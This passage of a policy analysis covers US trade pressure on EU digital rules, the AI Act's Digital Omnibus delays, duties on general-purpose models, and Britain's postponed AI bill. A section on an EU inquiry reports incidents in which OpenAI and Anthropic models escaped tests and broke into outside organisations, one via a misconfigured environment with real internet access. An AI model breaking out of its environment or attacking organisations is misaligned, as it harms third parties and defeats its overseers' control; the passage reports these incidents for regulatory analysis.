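The official documents behind the trade dispute don't name the AI Act. The February 2025 memorandum targets digital taxes, limits on data transfers and rules on digital services. The accompanying White House fact sheet singled out the DMA and DSA, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). In a July 2026 letter, American lawmakers asked for an investigation of the same two laws, according to Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026). Trump's post that month was about fines on Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and others, and the Commission had imposed none of those fines under the AI Act.

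But the memorandum covers any foreign regulation that could inhibit an American company's growth or operation, a definition broad enough to include the AI Act. American officials have also opposed the act outside the trade cases. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. CAISI also has official instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation.

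The AI Act is therefore not a declared target of the Section 301 action, though it could easily become one. The USTR's notice, if it comes, will show how broad the case is. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic might matter more than the wording of any document, because Trump complains mostly about penalties on American companies.

### The American charge of discrimination

Townhall accuses European governments of punishing American companies "for the crime of outperforming their European competitors" while spending billions of euros on European alternatives. It cites France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, who called a Google fine of roughly $5 billion "a new revenue stream" that could reduce member states' payments to the EU budget. It also objects that a European Parliament committee took up proposals in November that could let telecom companies charge American platforms for network use.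 The EU had promised in its 2025 trade agreement with the United States not to introduce such fees. ITIF makes a similar complaint about the DMA. In its *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), Rodrigo Balbontin calls European fines "resource-extractive".

The Commission has consistently rejected the charge, as Stanciuc notes. It says the same thresholds apply to every company that does business in the EU, wherever it comes from. Of the seven gatekeepers on the Commission's list, ByteDance is Chinese, and the other six are American or, like the travel platform Booking, have an American parent.

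That count alone doesn't prove discrimination, since American companies own most of the largest platforms. The DMA's list of services is better evidence for the American side. It includes app stores, search engines and social networks but not music streaming, so Spotify isn't covered however large it becomes. European legislators could reply that far more businesses depend on an app store than on a streaming service. Haddad's remark is weaker evidence than it appears, because fines reduce member states' contributions whatever the offender's nationality, and a French minister doesn't decide the Commission's cases.

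The USTR may be able to propose tariffs over the DMA without finding that it discriminates. In the factory capacity case, finding foreign practices "unreasonable" was enough.

The charge of discrimination against American companies would be harder to make against the AI Act. Mistral has the same kind of duties as OpenAI, and European banks and manufacturers must comply with the rules on high-risk systems. American officials could still argue that the rules for the most powerful models have an unequal effect, because American companies make most of those models.

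### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

While Washington was attacking its digital laws, the EU decided to ease parts of the AI Act. The Commission proposed a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. It wanted the high-risk duties to begin once technical standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around:

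- For stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education, the duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027.
- For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys, they moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

A company that makes a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. The estimates of several thousand euros or more per system are for these duties. Standards would reduce the work by turning general terms such as "appropriate" accuracy into measurable tests. Without them, each company would have to pay lawyers and engineers to guess what a regulator will accept. However, someone rejected by faulty hiring software in 2027 will have less protection than under the original act.

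The EU also extended some of the relief for small businesses to companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in revenue. These companies can keep simpler records and face a lower limit on fines. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher. The limit for a smaller company is whichever is lower, so a software maker with €100 million in revenue would owe at most €3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are far too large to qualify.

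The most serious objection to the delay is that it lets another 16 months of products qualify for an exemption. The AI Act generally exempts systems sold before the high-risk duties take effect unless their makers later change the design significantly, although those for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the duties, while a rival that launches a similar tool in January 2028 would have to meet them all. The delay also gives companies a reason to rush products out before the deadline and then avoid improving them much.

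The size of this gap depends on what regulators consider a significant change. Most software companies update their products often, and many will replace the AI model inside a hiring tool within a year or two. Few exemptions will last long if a new model counts as a significant change, but otherwise a system could stay outside the rules for many years.

### Why the EU changed course

American pressure was one of several possible reasons for the Omnibus, and they all pushed in the same direction:

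- Late standards gave the Commission a practical reason to wait. Europe's standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the documents that companies needed.
- European companies lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.
- The EU had become more worried about its economy. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed regulation for part of Europe's weak growth in a 2024 report. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules.
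- American officials wanted lighter rules. In November 2025 a senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration.

The EU's choice of what to postpone helps to distinguish between these reasons. American developers would have gained most from a delay to the duties on general-purpose models, a delay that European companies had also requested. The EU kept those duties on schedule and postponed duties that affect thousands of European businesses, for which standards were late. In its proposal, the Commission also sought more authority over products that developers build on their own general-purpose models. American pressure probably strengthened officials who already wanted a delay, but it seems unlikely that the main purpose of the Omnibus was to satisfy Washington.

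There is better evidence that the threats affected enforcement. According to Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, which cites the Financial Times, by September 2026 the threats had influenced the Commission's approach to cases against American companies for 18 months. One European official said that Brussels avoids needless provocation over technology. Anthony Whelan, the EU's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure stops it from opening investigations. The July fine on Google is consistent with both accounts. It was about 0.25% of the roughly $400 billion that Google's parent company earns in yearly revenue, and the maximum was 10%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the Commission fined Google despite repeated warnings.

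The threats may also be losing their effect. According to Chapman's *'Tide is turning'*, many European governments were less afraid of a clash with Trump after the Republicans lost the midterm elections. Several leaders supported a digital tax that would affect Google, Meta and Amazon, though Ireland and Malta opposed it.

### Duties on general-purpose models

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, and it sets no minimum revenue for the developer.

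A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, while California allows 15 days for an ordinary incident.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

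Under the AI Act, the largest fine for a developer with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Act therefore gives the biggest companies a much stronger financial reason to comply, but it also puts more of their money at risk if the rules are unclear. Like the state laws, it doesn't require approval before a developer releases a model, so it is still far from the licensing system that David Sacks fears.

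### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first important test concerns incidents in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's broke into three other organisations. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European organisations, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments. The US Federal Trade Commission is also questioning both companies, but it must look for harm to consumers, while the AI Office can ask directly about their safety work.

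On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has therefore not yet accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law.

The companies' best defence may be the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed the act's reach as soon as the inquiry became public in October. They had doubts because both companies' incidents took place during tests, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

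People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the act supports this view, since it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The research exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but this may help the Commission less because Anthropic meant its test to be a simulation. Its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment and given the model access to the real internet. It is not clear that legislators had this kind of accident in mind when they excluded real-world tests from the exemption.

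The outcome could depend on when events happened. If a model was already on sale in Europe when it broke out, its developer would have trouble arguing that the test was research before release. Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents, went to selected customers in June, so it matters whether the incidents came before or after that. The companies can also point out that they disclosed the break-ins before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The duties were already binding, but a court might not let the Commission fine a company for conduct that predates its power to impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the risk assessments were still inadequate in the autumn.

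Under a wide exemption, the AI Act would do little about accidents like the one in 2026. A developer could use a dangerous model internally for months, and European law would not require it to control the model. California at least requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But a narrow exemption would let officials in Brussels judge experiments in San Francisco on models that no European has used, which would strengthen Trump's complaint about foreign interference.

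American users would lose some protection if trade pressure stopped the inquiry. Developers sell much the same models in Europe and the United States, so a safeguard that the AI Office demanded would probably help Americans too, and Congress has passed no law that could replace it. Relief from the DMA would not reduce this protection. An American negotiator could therefore seek lower fines for Google's search business without asking the EU to drop its questions about escaped agents.

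### Britain's postponed AI bill

Britain left the EU before the AI Act was passed and has no comparable law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but ministers have since delayed the bill several times. British newspapers attributed the delays partly to a wish to align with the Trump administration. Ministers were also in a dispute over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work. As with the Omnibus, American influence is plausible but hard to separate from a domestic reason for delay.

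A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In his 30 November speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. He wants to negotiate it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

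This order has some advantages for a medium-sized country. If Britain alone imposed heavy duties on developers, they might release their models there later than elsewhere. An agreement that included the United States and China would spread the burden among competitors. But Trump has already rejected international control of AI, and G20 declarations don't bind anyone. Principles weak enough for every member to accept might add little to what the companies have already promised.

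Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only with the developers' consent. Parliament could pass a law making access a condition of selling a model in Britain, without waiting for the G20. Such a law would not have restored the institute's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic would still have needed an American licence.
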